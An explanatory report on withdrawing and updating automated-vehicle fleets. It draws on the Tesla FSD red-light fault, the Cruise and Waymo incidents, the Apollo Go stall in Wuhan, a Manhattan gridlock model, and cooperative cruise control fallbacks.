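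Tesla executives had earlier said they were developing a separate "V14 Lite" for these cars, according to Teslarati. If engineers retrained the larger network to stop for red lights, the smaller one would still have the fault. They could reuse the training examples but would have to train and test the smaller network separately. It might not learn the behaviour as well. A rule applied to the planned path might be easier to transfer, as long as the older car recognised the light.

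Musk has said that Hardware 3 will never run unsupervised Full Self-Driving. On the October earnings call, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about upgrading these cars, as Lambert reported. In December Musk agreed that owners who had paid for the system could transfer it to a newer car, but gave no start date. A transfer helps the customer but not the next driver of the old car, if that driver can still use the old version.

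### How fast a repair can spread

A recall in May 2026 shows that Tesla can update Hardware 3 cars quickly. Software version 2026.8.6 could delay the rear-view camera image when a driver shifted into reverse. The recall covered 218,868 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. News Ghana reported that more than 99.92% of the cars already had the corrected version, 2026.8.6.1, when the recall was announced, leaving at most about 175 without it.

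By contrast, about one in ten cars in the Autopilot recall still lacked the remedy more than four months after Tesla began sending it out. The two recalls covered different groups of cars. Every car in the camera recall had the faulty version 2026.8.6, so nearly all of them had probably installed an update within the previous few months. The Autopilot recall also included cars that had been parked for a long time, had no connection or belonged to people who ignored updates. A red-light fault present in many versions would affect those cars too.

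The camera recall also involved a small correction. The 99.92% figure measures how well Tesla delivered that correction, not how long its engineers would need to repair a neural network's response to traffic lights.

While old and new versions coexist, the share of the original failures that remains is

remaining = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

where *s* is the share of driving done by updated cars and *k* is how many times less often they fail. Tesla says that version 15 handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version. It has not said whether this applies to red lights, but the figure can serve as an example:

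| Share of driving with the repair | Failures left if the repair is 25 times better | Failures left if it is 50 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 51% |
| 90% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| 99.92% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

When only half the driving has the repair, making it twice as good prevents almost no additional failures. Tesla would do better to get the existing repair into more cars. If Hardware 3 cars did a fifth of the driving and never received a repair, at least 20% of the failures would remain, however good the repair was in other cars. Once nearly every car has the repair, almost all the remaining failures come from flaws in the repair itself.

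Drivers also need to know which software version their car has. Someone who reads that Tesla has fixed the red-light problem may watch the road less closely, even though their own car is still waiting for the update or can't run it. Tesla could reduce this risk by showing a message about the fault in each car that still has it.

### Evidence from the other fleet

Tesla's taxis could provide useful but limited evidence that a repair works. Suppose they had encountered one red light per mile over two million miles and had never run one. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 670,000. If the 1.74 million supervised cars each encountered ten red lights a day, that rate would mean about 26 failures daily. The taxis also operate in only eight cities, so they would never have driven through the junction in Joppa.

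The supervised cars cover far more roads, but their drivers hide some of the failures. If drivers catch a fraction *c* of the red lights that the software would run, then

failure rate without a driver = recorded violation rate / (1 − *c*)

If drivers stop the car nine out of ten times that it would otherwise run a red light, the same software would run ten times as many red lights in a driverless taxi on similar roads. Counting drivers' interventions helps estimate how often the software would fail unsupervised, but a driver who brakes early may have stopped a car that was about to brake anyway. Tesla can replay the scene to estimate what the software would have done.

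The crash records have gaps too. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's view that this could have led to under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records.

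Tesla should count failures separately for each software version, computer and fleet. A combined rate could fall because more people had bought new cars, even if the old ones had not improved. The safest road test of a red-light repair for taxis would use Model Y taxis with trained employees behind the wheel. Cybercabs have no steering wheel, so they should get the repair only after those tests.

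## Stopping every car at once: Cruise, San Francisco and Wuhan

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, took its whole driverless fleet out of service later that month. A company can withdraw its cars before it has a fix, but they still need somewhere to stop. Many driverless taxis stopped in the middle of traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026.

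### A crash the software misread

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a human driver in the next lane hit the woman first and threw her to the ground in front of the taxi. The taxi braked hard and steered right but still hit her before it stopped. Its software was designed to then either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (TFLcar, *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*).

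After a minor collision, pulling over is usually right, but here the supposedly safe manoeuvre was itself the dangerous behaviour.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out whether this could happen again. On 26 October it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For 950 cars each driving 1,000 miles a week, that means between once every ten weeks and once every two years. If the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 had the same fault and drove equally far, such a collision could happen between twice a week and once every five weeks.

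The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the company had changed the collision software, and that with this change the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise had already installed the change in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to service.

That describes the result in one crash, and Cruise did not say what the new software would do if somebody were lying in a slightly different place. A cruder rule would keep a car stopped after any collision until a person had checked underneath it. This would block lanes after harmless scrapes, but it would not depend on the car classifying the impact correctly.

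The recall also did not cover what the cars did before a collision. After two reports of crashes, NHTSA had opened an investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, and it had found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Grounding a small fleet

California's DMV had already ordered the "immediate suspension" of Cruise's driverless cars when the company paused them on 26 October, according to Just Auto's *Cruise recalls all cars off the road*. Cruise extended the pause to every city where it operated.

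State officials considered the cars a risk to public safety, and they also objected to the company's conduct. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has researched transport technology for more than 50 years, wrote in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that Cruise lost its authority to carry passengers after failing to report the crash completely and on time. New software could stop a car from dragging someone, but it could not make up for the company's failure to report the crash properly.

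Cruise could ground its fleet with little effect on travel. If each of the 950 cars had made 15 trips a day, the fleet would have made about 14,000. San Francisco's roughly 800,000 residents probably make a couple of million trips a day, so the cars would have accounted for less than 1% of those trips even if all of them had worked there. Their passengers could take a bus or a taxi with a driver. Cruise and General Motors owned every car, so no private owner lost the use of one.

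The same decision would affect many more people now. In November 2026, after losing its freeway service, Waymo was still providing half a million trips a week, about five times the estimate for Cruise. Its passengers could still find other transport, but perhaps not if they all needed it at once on a Friday evening.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

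Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer at already congested junctions, which made the congestion worse.

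The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Waymo did not say how many crossings went badly, so the figure gives no failure rate. Even if only 1% had gone wrong, about 70 approaches to junctions would have been blocked.

A lack of staff may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo did not mention. If some cars' requests never reached the staff, hiring more people would not have helped those cars.

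As the power cut went on, city officials asked residents to keep off the streets. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in batches. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening.

Waymo then began sending the fleet an update that gives cars information about power cuts in their area, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems sensible, because a car that detects no light can't always tell whether the signal is dead or it has failed to detect a working one. If the whole district has no power, a dead signal is much more likely. Hundreds of cars had been sending staff much the same query, and the information about power cuts could resolve it in most cases.

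It also removes a human check, which matters most where the information is wrong. For example, one junction may have a backup battery, so crossing traffic still has a green light. An all-way stop was also the wrong rule at some junctions that day, because police were directing traffic by hand. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its cars for responding badly to officers directing traffic.

### A queue for remote assistance

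Waymo has not published how many staff it had or how long the cars waited, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 800 taxis are on the road and 20 people answer their requests. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the staff can give 2,400 an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, which keeps about seven of the 20 people busy.

In a power cut, each car also reaches 12 dark traffic signals an hour and requests confirmation at a quarter of them, which raises its total from one request an hour to four. If every car kept moving, the fleet would send 3,200 requests an hour, 800 more than the staff can answer.

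The backlog does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. It grows until the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can handle:

cars moving = answers per hour / requests per moving car per hour

If remote operators can answer 2,400 requests an hour and each moving car needs help four times an hour, 600 cars can be moving at any moment. The other 200 cars in the fleet are stopped, for five minutes each on average. If the scenes are confusing and each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, only 300 cars are moving at any moment.

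| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Staff | Time per answer | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1 | 20 | 30 s | 7 | 30 s |
| Power cut | 4 | 20 | 30 s | 200 | 5 min |
| Power cut, slower answers | 4 | 20 | 60 s | 500 | 25 min |
| Power cut, half the confirmations | 2.5 | 20 | 30 s | 18 | 33 s |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 4 | 40 | 30 s | 26 | 30 s |

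Halving the confirmations cuts the number of stationary cars from 200 to 18, because the staff can then keep up with the requests. Doubling the staff works nearly as well, but the company would need the extra 20 people at their desks within minutes of an unpredicted power cut.

The table treats every car as separate, but in San Francisco some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS, a technology centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out. If three taxis are queued, answering the third doesn't help until the first has moved. Staff who take requests in order of arrival may therefore waste some answers. They would do better to see all the cars at a junction together and release the one in front first.

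If the phone network fails completely, the number of staff makes no difference. If each car requests help at random, four times an hour on average, half the cars would be stuck within about ten minutes and 98% within an hour.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go taxis began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, according to the police statement in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more in a video that The Standard described. Wuhan had more than 1,000 of the cars, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps one in ten stopped. (Other outlets put the fleet in the hundreds, which would make the share larger.)

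Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reported that the cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over, some of them in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Many of them would have been safer moving, unlike the Cruise car, which had moved when it should have stayed still.

Passengers could open the doors, but getting out on an expressway meant stepping into traffic. Some waited nearly two hours. One passenger said his emergency calls from the car kept cutting off and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) quotes another passenger as saying that the screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes and that he should keep his seat belt on. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, got an answer within seconds, and left the car. Police and Apollo Go staff went from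 car to car to get the remaining passengers out, and had towed the cars away by the early hours of 1 April.

The police reported no injuries. TechNode reported several rear-end crashes, but Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) says there were no accidents. Carscoops described dashcam footage of a driver hitting the back of a stalled robotaxi, so at least one collision almost certainly happened.

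### The unexplained cause

The police's preliminary judgment was only that a "system failure" had probably stopped the cars. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety response that stopped them on the spot. Industry analysts cited by TechNode gave a similar explanation but also thought a software flaw was possible. A customer service agent told the passenger who got through that there was a "network fault", which fits a lost connection, but the agent may not have known the cause that evening.

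By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that the cause was still undisclosed, so the lost connection remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

The repair depends on which explanation is right. If the cars lost their connection but could otherwise drive normally, Baidu could let them continue offline to a safer place. If a bad command from the cloud disrupted the driving software, a fallback that used the same software might have failed too. Baidu would then need to check commands before the cars acted on them, or give the cars a separate controller.

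Wuhan had some warning of the problem. FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars stalled there in July 2024 and caused a traffic jam. Staff can clear a few stalled cars one by one, but they can't reach 100 at once, particularly when the cars have blocked the roads the staff need to use.

### Four months without rides

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars that month, so companies could not add cars or enter more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The authorities grounded only the fleet that had failed, and Apollo Go's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

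A national safety review ended in late June, and permits gradually began to return in some cities. Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily described these as outlying areas with simpler traffic, and reported that customers in one of them ordered rides but waited a long time without getting a car.

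On 27 November 虎嗅网 reported that Apollo Go was running road tests in one of the three districts to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. This seems to conflict with the August rides, unless those rides were part of a limited trial or had stopped again. Either way, a stoppage that police cleared overnight had disrupted the service for nearly eight months.

FintecDaily gives a peak of 20 trips a day per car, so 1,000 cars would have made up to 2.5 million trips in the four months without rides. The true loss was probably smaller.

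When service returned, Apollo Go's terms listed network faults, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. The driver who ran into the back of a stalled taxi had not accepted these risks.

### Stalled cars in Manhattan

A hundred stopped cars disrupted parts of Wuhan. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many stopped cars would break up Manhattan's road network. The study assumed that hackers had stopped the cars, but the effect on traffic is the same whatever the cause.

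They assumed that the cars stop at the same moment, at random places, and stay there. A road is blocked when stalled cars in neighbouring lanes stand so close together that no other car can weave between them. They set that distance at 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. For a two-lane road of length *L*, with *n* stalled cars in each lane, the chance of a complete block is

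P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*²), where *q* = (14/*L*)(2 − 14/*L*)

Here *q* is the chance that one particular pair of cars, one in each lane, stands close enough to close the gap, and *n*² is the number of such pairs. A three-lane road needs three cars in the right positions, so *q*² replaces *q* and *n*³ replaces *n*². On a one-kilometre road this gives:

| Stalled cars in each lane | Chance of blocking two lanes | Chance of blocking three lanes |
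|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

The formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations, and it also matched calculations based on real drivers' recorded positions. The number of cars still able to move made little difference to whether a road was completely blocked.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. Below about 10 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off, and people could reach nearly every hospital and fire station. At about 13, the street network split into disconnected areas of similar size. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. Thirteen stalled cars per kilometre is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads bumper to bumper, or roughly 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic.

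Traffic would slow severely before that point. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 10% of cars at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly, and stalling 20% would stop traffic altogether. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, said the real thresholds would probably be much lower, because the model left out traffic spilling from blocked roads into open ones. He also expected cities without Manhattan's regular grid to do worse.

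Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to break up a city in this way. In the model, up to about 2,500 stalled cars would leave more than 95% of Manhattan's street connections open, and Waymo had about 4,000 cars across all its cities in October 2026. But in one simulation, 2,500 stalled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Wuhan's cars also stopped on main roads and expressways, not at random places, and one stationary car on such a road can delay thousands of people without blocking every lane.

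### Bringing the cars in

According to the formula, stopping fewer cars at a time makes a complete block less likely. With six stalled cars in each lane, a two-lane road has a 64% chance of being completely blocked. If half of the cars stop and leave before the other half stop, each group has a 22% chance of blocking the road, and the chance that at least one group does is 40%. On a three-lane road, the risk falls from 15% to 4%.

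Where the cars stop matters more. If every car on a road with two lanes in the same direction pulls into the right-hand lane, they can't block the left-hand one, however many there are. They still close one of the two lanes, so a car park or a wide shoulder is better. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that stops in its lane blocks everyone behind who can't safely overtake.

A company can usually let the cars finish their trips first. If all 950 of Cruise's cars had driven another ten miles, they would have covered 9,500 miles. By the company's most pessimistic estimate, the chance of another such collision in that distance was about one in 1,000. Stopping 950 cars in traffic would almost certainly have been more dangerous. With a more common fault, however, such as one that occurred once in 10,000 miles, the company should expect about one more failure during those last trips,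 and would have to shorten them or stop the cars at the nearest safe place.

Depot capacity also limits how quickly a company can withdraw its cars. Suppose 1,000 cars head for home at once and arrive evenly over half an hour, but the depots can admit only ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are inside and 700 are waiting in the street, in a line nearly five kilometres long at seven metres per car. If the company sends 300 cars in the first half-hour and leaves the rest parked until there is room, almost no line needs to form. Waymo withdrew its cars in waves like this during the power cut.

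The right stopping place also depends on what the car can still do safely:

| What has gone wrong | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| A rare fault in one driving behaviour | Finish the trip, take no new passengers and wait for a turn at the depot |
| No connection, but normal driving | Continue to a nearby stopping place stored in the car |
| Remote staff too busy to answer | Cross dark junctions by a cautious local rule, or wait out of the traffic lane |
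| A collision the car can't interpret | Stay still until somebody has checked around and under it |
| Failed sensors or steering | Stop at once with hazard lights on |

The failures in the second and third rows require a fallback that works without remote staff. The car needs a stored map of places to stop and enough computing power on board to reach one. A draft of China's new safety standard would require cars to manage such failures themselves, 凤凰网 reported. If the next expressway exit is two kilometres away, a car travelling at 60 km/h can get its passenger off the road in two minutes.

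Companies can also keep one failure from reaching every car. Vivek and colleagues calculated that if 20 separate networks each served 5% of connected cars, the failure of one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting Manhattan's streets into disconnected parts. A robotaxi company could divide its cars among several independent groups of servers, and mix the groups on each street so that neighbouring cars don't stop together. This would not help if all the servers received the same faulty update at once, so the company would need to stage server updates too.

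After the power cut, Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. A company can produce some of that proof in advance by cutting the connection to a few dozen cars on different roads, with employees at the wheel and without warning the remote staff, and recording where each car stops.

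## Switching off cooperation between cars that follow one another

The taxis that stalled in Wuhan may have lost contact with Baidu's computers. Cars can also depend on contact with each other. In one well-studied form of coordinated driving, each car receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, so it can safely follow much more closely. If a company switches this function off in one car, the car behind may lose information it needs, even though its own software hasn't changed.

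### Following by radar and by radio

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar or a camera to measure the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. It usually aims for

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The standstill distance is the space between the cars when both have stopped. The time gap is the additional distance between them when moving, measured in seconds of driving. With a standstill distance of 3 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) follows 48 metres behind the car ahead.

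The time gap is also roughly how long the follower can wait to brake after the leader does. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, a follower with a time gap of half a second has to start braking within about half a second of the leader.

Cooperative adaptive cruise control makes such short gaps possible. The car ahead broadcasts the acceleration its computer has just commanded, so the follower can begin to brake before its radar detects any change in speed. According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, this signal may account for about 80% of the follower's control action. If the radio fails, the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own sensors.

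### How a small slowdown grows

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. Suppose the first car slows by 6 mph. If each follower slows by 10% less than the car ahead, the seventh follower slows by 2.9 mph, but if each slows by 10% more, the seventh slows by 11.7 mph.

Disturbances grow because followers respond late. By the time a car starts to slow, it is already too close, so it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while to restore the gap. The next car must then respond to a larger slowdown.

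Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. None was string stable. In one test, seven identical cars followed a leader that slowed by 6 mph. The slowdown grew to 25 mph by the last car, whose cruise control switched itself off. On average, each car amplified the slowdown by about 23%.

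Gunter and colleagues described the cars with a simple model, in which a car's acceleration is *k*₁ times the error in its gap plus *k*₂ times the speed difference from the car ahead. Ignoring sensor delays, a line of such cars is string stable when

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

where *T* is the time gap. A longer gap helps, and so does a stronger response to the speed difference. In an example from the paper, both constants are 0.2 and the time gap is 1.5 seconds. The left-hand side is then only 1.05, so disturbances grow. The cars would need a time gap of about 2.3 seconds.

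### Estimating the missing acceleration

When the radio fails, a car can fall back on ordinary cruise control, but it then needs a much longer gap to the car ahead. *Graceful degradation of cooperative adaptive cruise control* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2015) presents an intermediate mode, in which the following car uses its radar and its own speed to estimate how hard the car ahead is accelerating or braking. The controller uses this estimate in place of the radio signal.

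The estimate is worse than the signal in two ways. It describes what the car ahead is already doing, whereas the radio reports what its computer has just commanded. The filter that removes noise from the radar data also adds a delay and tends to underestimate the acceleration. Even so, the estimate greatly reduced the time gap that the cars needed for string stability:

| How the car follows | Minimum time gap | Gap at 108 km/h | Extra length of a ten-car line | Cars per lane per hour |
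|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the radio signal | 0.25 s | 10.5 m | – | 7,200 |
| With the estimate | 1.23 s | 40 m | 265 m | 2,400 |
| With neither | 3.16 s | 98 m | 786 m | 1,100 |

The time gaps come from Ploeg and colleagues. The other columns follow from the spacing rule, assuming cars 4.5 metres long and a standstill distance of 3 metres. The team also tested the method on the road in adapted Toyota Priuses and found that it limited the growth of disturbances better than falling back to ordinary cruise control.

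The last column is calculated for a lane in which every car follows in the same way. A busy motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour. If a lane full of cooperating cars fell back to time gaps of 3.16 seconds, it could carry only about half as many, and a traffic jam would form behind them. If the cars used the estimate instead, the lane could still carry normal traffic.

Ploeg and colleagues obtained the figure of 3.16 seconds by removing the radio signal from a controller designed to use one, so it does not apply to every cruise control. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for one-tenth-scale cars that needs only 1.2 seconds without radio. A company that develops a good fallback in advance can therefore switch off cooperation using much less extra road space.

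### Widening the gaps before ending cooperation

A company that deliberately switches off cooperation has an advantage over one whose radio link fails, because the link still works while the cars prepare. *In-Vehicle Human-Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without that preparation. Fifty people sat in a moving simulator that followed 10 metres behind another car at 80 km/h. The link failed just as the car ahead began to brake, and the participants had to take over.

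Drivers crashed in 18% to 45% of trials, depending on how hard the car ahead braked and whether they had a display showing the gap and the state of the link. The display didn't help them avoid crashes, and the crash rate was higher with it, though the difference may have been chance. At the test speed, 10 metres is a time gap of 0.45 seconds, and few people can move a foot to the brake that quickly. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* assumes that the driver cannot be the backup, and has the car recalculate a safe distance from whatever sensor data it still has.

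A deliberate switch-off should therefore happen in this order:

1. The company stops cars from joining or forming new lines.
2. The cars already in a line widen their gaps while they continue to exchange accelerations.
3. Each car checks with its own sensors that its gap is long enough, then stops using the radio signal.
4. A car stops broadcasting only when no car behind is using its messages.

In the third step, the car can gradually reduce the weight it gives to the radio signal. *Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* proposes mixing the outputs of several controllers in this way, so that passengers don't feel a jolt when the car changes mode.

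The second step, widening the gaps, can take a minute or more. To go from a time gap of 0.25 seconds to 1.23 at 108 km/h, each car has to drop back another 29 metres from the car ahead. These distances add up, so the tenth car has to drop back 265 metres relative to the first. If all the gaps widen at once by half a metre per second, the line needs about a minute, and the last car has to slow to 92 km/h. If the cars widen their gaps one at a time, starting at the back, they can finish in a little over two minutes without any car driving more than 7 km/h slower than the leader. The second method disrupts the traffic behind less, but the cars at the front stay close together the longest.

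Human drivers may also move into the new spaces. A car without a radio would then split the line in two, and the car behind it would have to rely on its own sensors sooner than planned.

If the fault isn't urgent, the company can avoid most of this by letting each line break up as cars leave at their exits. If the fault is in the messages themselves, the order has to change, because a car that broadcasts gentle acceleration while braking would mislead its follower throughout the minute or two of widening. The follower should switch to its own estimate immediately and then widen the gap as quickly as it safely can. Disturbances would grow along the line in the meantime, but that is less dangerous than following false information at 10 metres.

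Böhm and colleagues widen gaps automatically when the radio link gets worse. In their design, each follower uses information from two cars ahead, and can keep a short gap as long as

own time gap + time gap of the car ahead ≥ response delay + radio delay

Their test cars had a response delay of 1.2 seconds. If two neighbouring cars each have a time gap of 0.8 seconds, the rule allows a radio delay of up to 0.4 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.6 seconds, the longest the team designed for, the follower has to increase its gap to 1.0 second. The increase is small because late information is still useful.

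The team tested this with four model cars and artificial radio delays. The cars handled a first increase in the delay just by recalculating how much weight to give each car ahead. After a second increase, the last car also widened its gap, then closed it when the link improved. The design avoids collisions once the gaps have settled, but Böhm and colleagues left the widening itself, the stage that matters most in a deliberate switch-off, for future work.

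### Lines with mixed software

While an update spreads, a line of cars may include some running the old software and some running the new. Suppose the update makes a car stop both using and broadcasting the radio signal. An updated car behind an old one is safe because it keeps a longer gap, but an old car behind an updated one may suddenly lose the signal while following at 10 metres.

If a share *s* of the cars has the update and they mix at random, the share of neighbouring pairs with this problem is *s*(1 − *s*). This peaks at 25% halfway through the rollout, or about two pairs in a ten-car line. A staged rollout would therefore prolong the most dangerous period.

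The company can avoid the problem by sending two updates. The first makes cars widen their gaps and stop using the signal, but keep broadcasting it. The second ends the broadcasts once no car in service depends on them. This is harder when the line includes cars from several makers, because no single company knows when the last car has stopped using the signal.

Receiving signals from more than one car also helps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) considers cars that receive signals from the two cars ahead, and gives each one four controllers. One uses both signals, two use one signal each, and the last is ordinary cruise control. If half the cars had stopped broadcasting, only a quarter of old cars would receive no signal and have to fall back to ordinary cruise control, compared with half if each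 car received signals only from the one in front.

Old software may also be unable to process new messages. In Böhm and colleagues' design, a car that changes its time gap has to notify all the cars behind it so they can recalculate how to follow. If the notification is a new type of message, cars running older software will probably ignore it. Engineers would need to include the message in the first version they release, before they have any reason to switch anything off.

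### A hundred cars near Nashville

Cars can also cooperate without following closely. In November 2022, researchers sent 100 specially equipped, supervised cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to test whether they could smooth the stop-and-go waves in heavy traffic. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes the cars as Nissan Rogues, though at least one was a Toyota RAV4.

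*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a system in which a central computer sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in the car adjusted the speed in place of the factory cruise control, using the factory sensors. When traffic ahead was stopping and starting, a controlled car held a steadier speed and let the gap in front of it grow and shrink, so the drivers behind had less reason to brake.

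Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used roadside cameras to measure the RAV4's effect on traffic. Speeds typically deviated from the average by 16 km/h among the cars in front of it and by 11 km/h among those up to 400 metres behind. The variance, which is the square of this deviation, was 52% lower behind the RAV4 (9.4 m²/s², compared with 19.6 in front).

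The waves began to return about 600 metres behind the RAV4, and the reduction disappeared over a distance of 1,400 metres. The result also comes from a single wave on one morning. However, waves continued through another lane with no controlled car, which makes it more likely that the RAV4 caused the reduction.

If cars in dense traffic are 30 metres apart, a 600-metre stretch holds about 20 cars, so one car can change the driving of about 20 people who may not know it is there. They would also notice the difference if a company switched it off. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic, while Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* puts the share at about 5% and reports that the cars reduced fuel use for everyone. A small share of cars could also make traffic worse. In Gunter and colleagues' study, cars on their ordinary factory settings amplified disturbances,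 so the human drivers behind such a car have to brake harder.

Switching off this kind of cooperation can be much easier than breaking up a closely spaced line. The RAV4 limited its speed so it could stop even if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, and it measured the gap with its own sensors. If it lost the phone network, it based its target speed on the recent speed of the car ahead. Its safe distance did not depend on messages, so a company could immediately switch off cooperation in such a car and leave ordinary cruise control running.

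The RAV4's radar lost the car ahead several times, for example on a bend. If the software had kept using the last measured speed of the car ahead, the RAV4 could have kept driving too slowly and dropped so far back that the radar never detected that car again. The team therefore had the software gradually increase the assumed gap, so that the RAV4 sped up until the radar detected the car ahead.

### What smoothing could save

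More recent work has estimated what traffic would lose without such a function. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same freeway. They calculated that cars making the same trips in the same time, but at smoother speeds, would emit 10–14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane. The reduction for trucks was about twice as large.

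This figure estimates the saving possible if every car's speed is smooth, so a few controlled cars should achieve less. Yet Ji and colleagues also list a 12–16% reduction from a field test of controllers trained by machine learning. The two figures come from different emission models and different traffic, so they don't show that a few cars can achieve the full saving.

Smoothing also needs space. Ji and colleagues allowed a car to fall up to 160 metres behind its original position, and note that some methods need twice as much. In earlier field tests, other drivers cut into such gaps or followed too closely out of impatience. A company could shorten the gaps without switching the function off, but the cars would then absorb less of each wave.

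Researchers are still working out how many automated cars a stretch of traffic needs to keep its flow stable. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that earlier calculations set the minimum share too high because they imposed a stricter condition than necessary. Its method requires only that no pattern of disturbance grows over time. The result is theoretical, so a company would still need to test in traffic how many cars it could safely withdraw from a smoothing scheme.

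### How few cars are linked

Almost no commercial cars today use radio to follow one another. Gunter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that connected cruise control was not yet available on commercial vehicles. In 2026, Böhm and colleagues still described ordinary adaptive cruise control as the commercial product and the radio-linked version as a promising extension. None of the removals and shutdowns at Tesla, Waymo, Cruise and Baidu involved a line of cars that depended on each other's acceleration.

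The first linked cars will also seldom meet. If 5% of cars have the radio and they mix at random, a linked car will have another directly ahead only 5% of the time. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) therefore simulates connected cars that change lanes to get behind one another. Such cars would form more lines than chance would produce, so a company could have many closely spaced lines to break up even while linked cars were rare.

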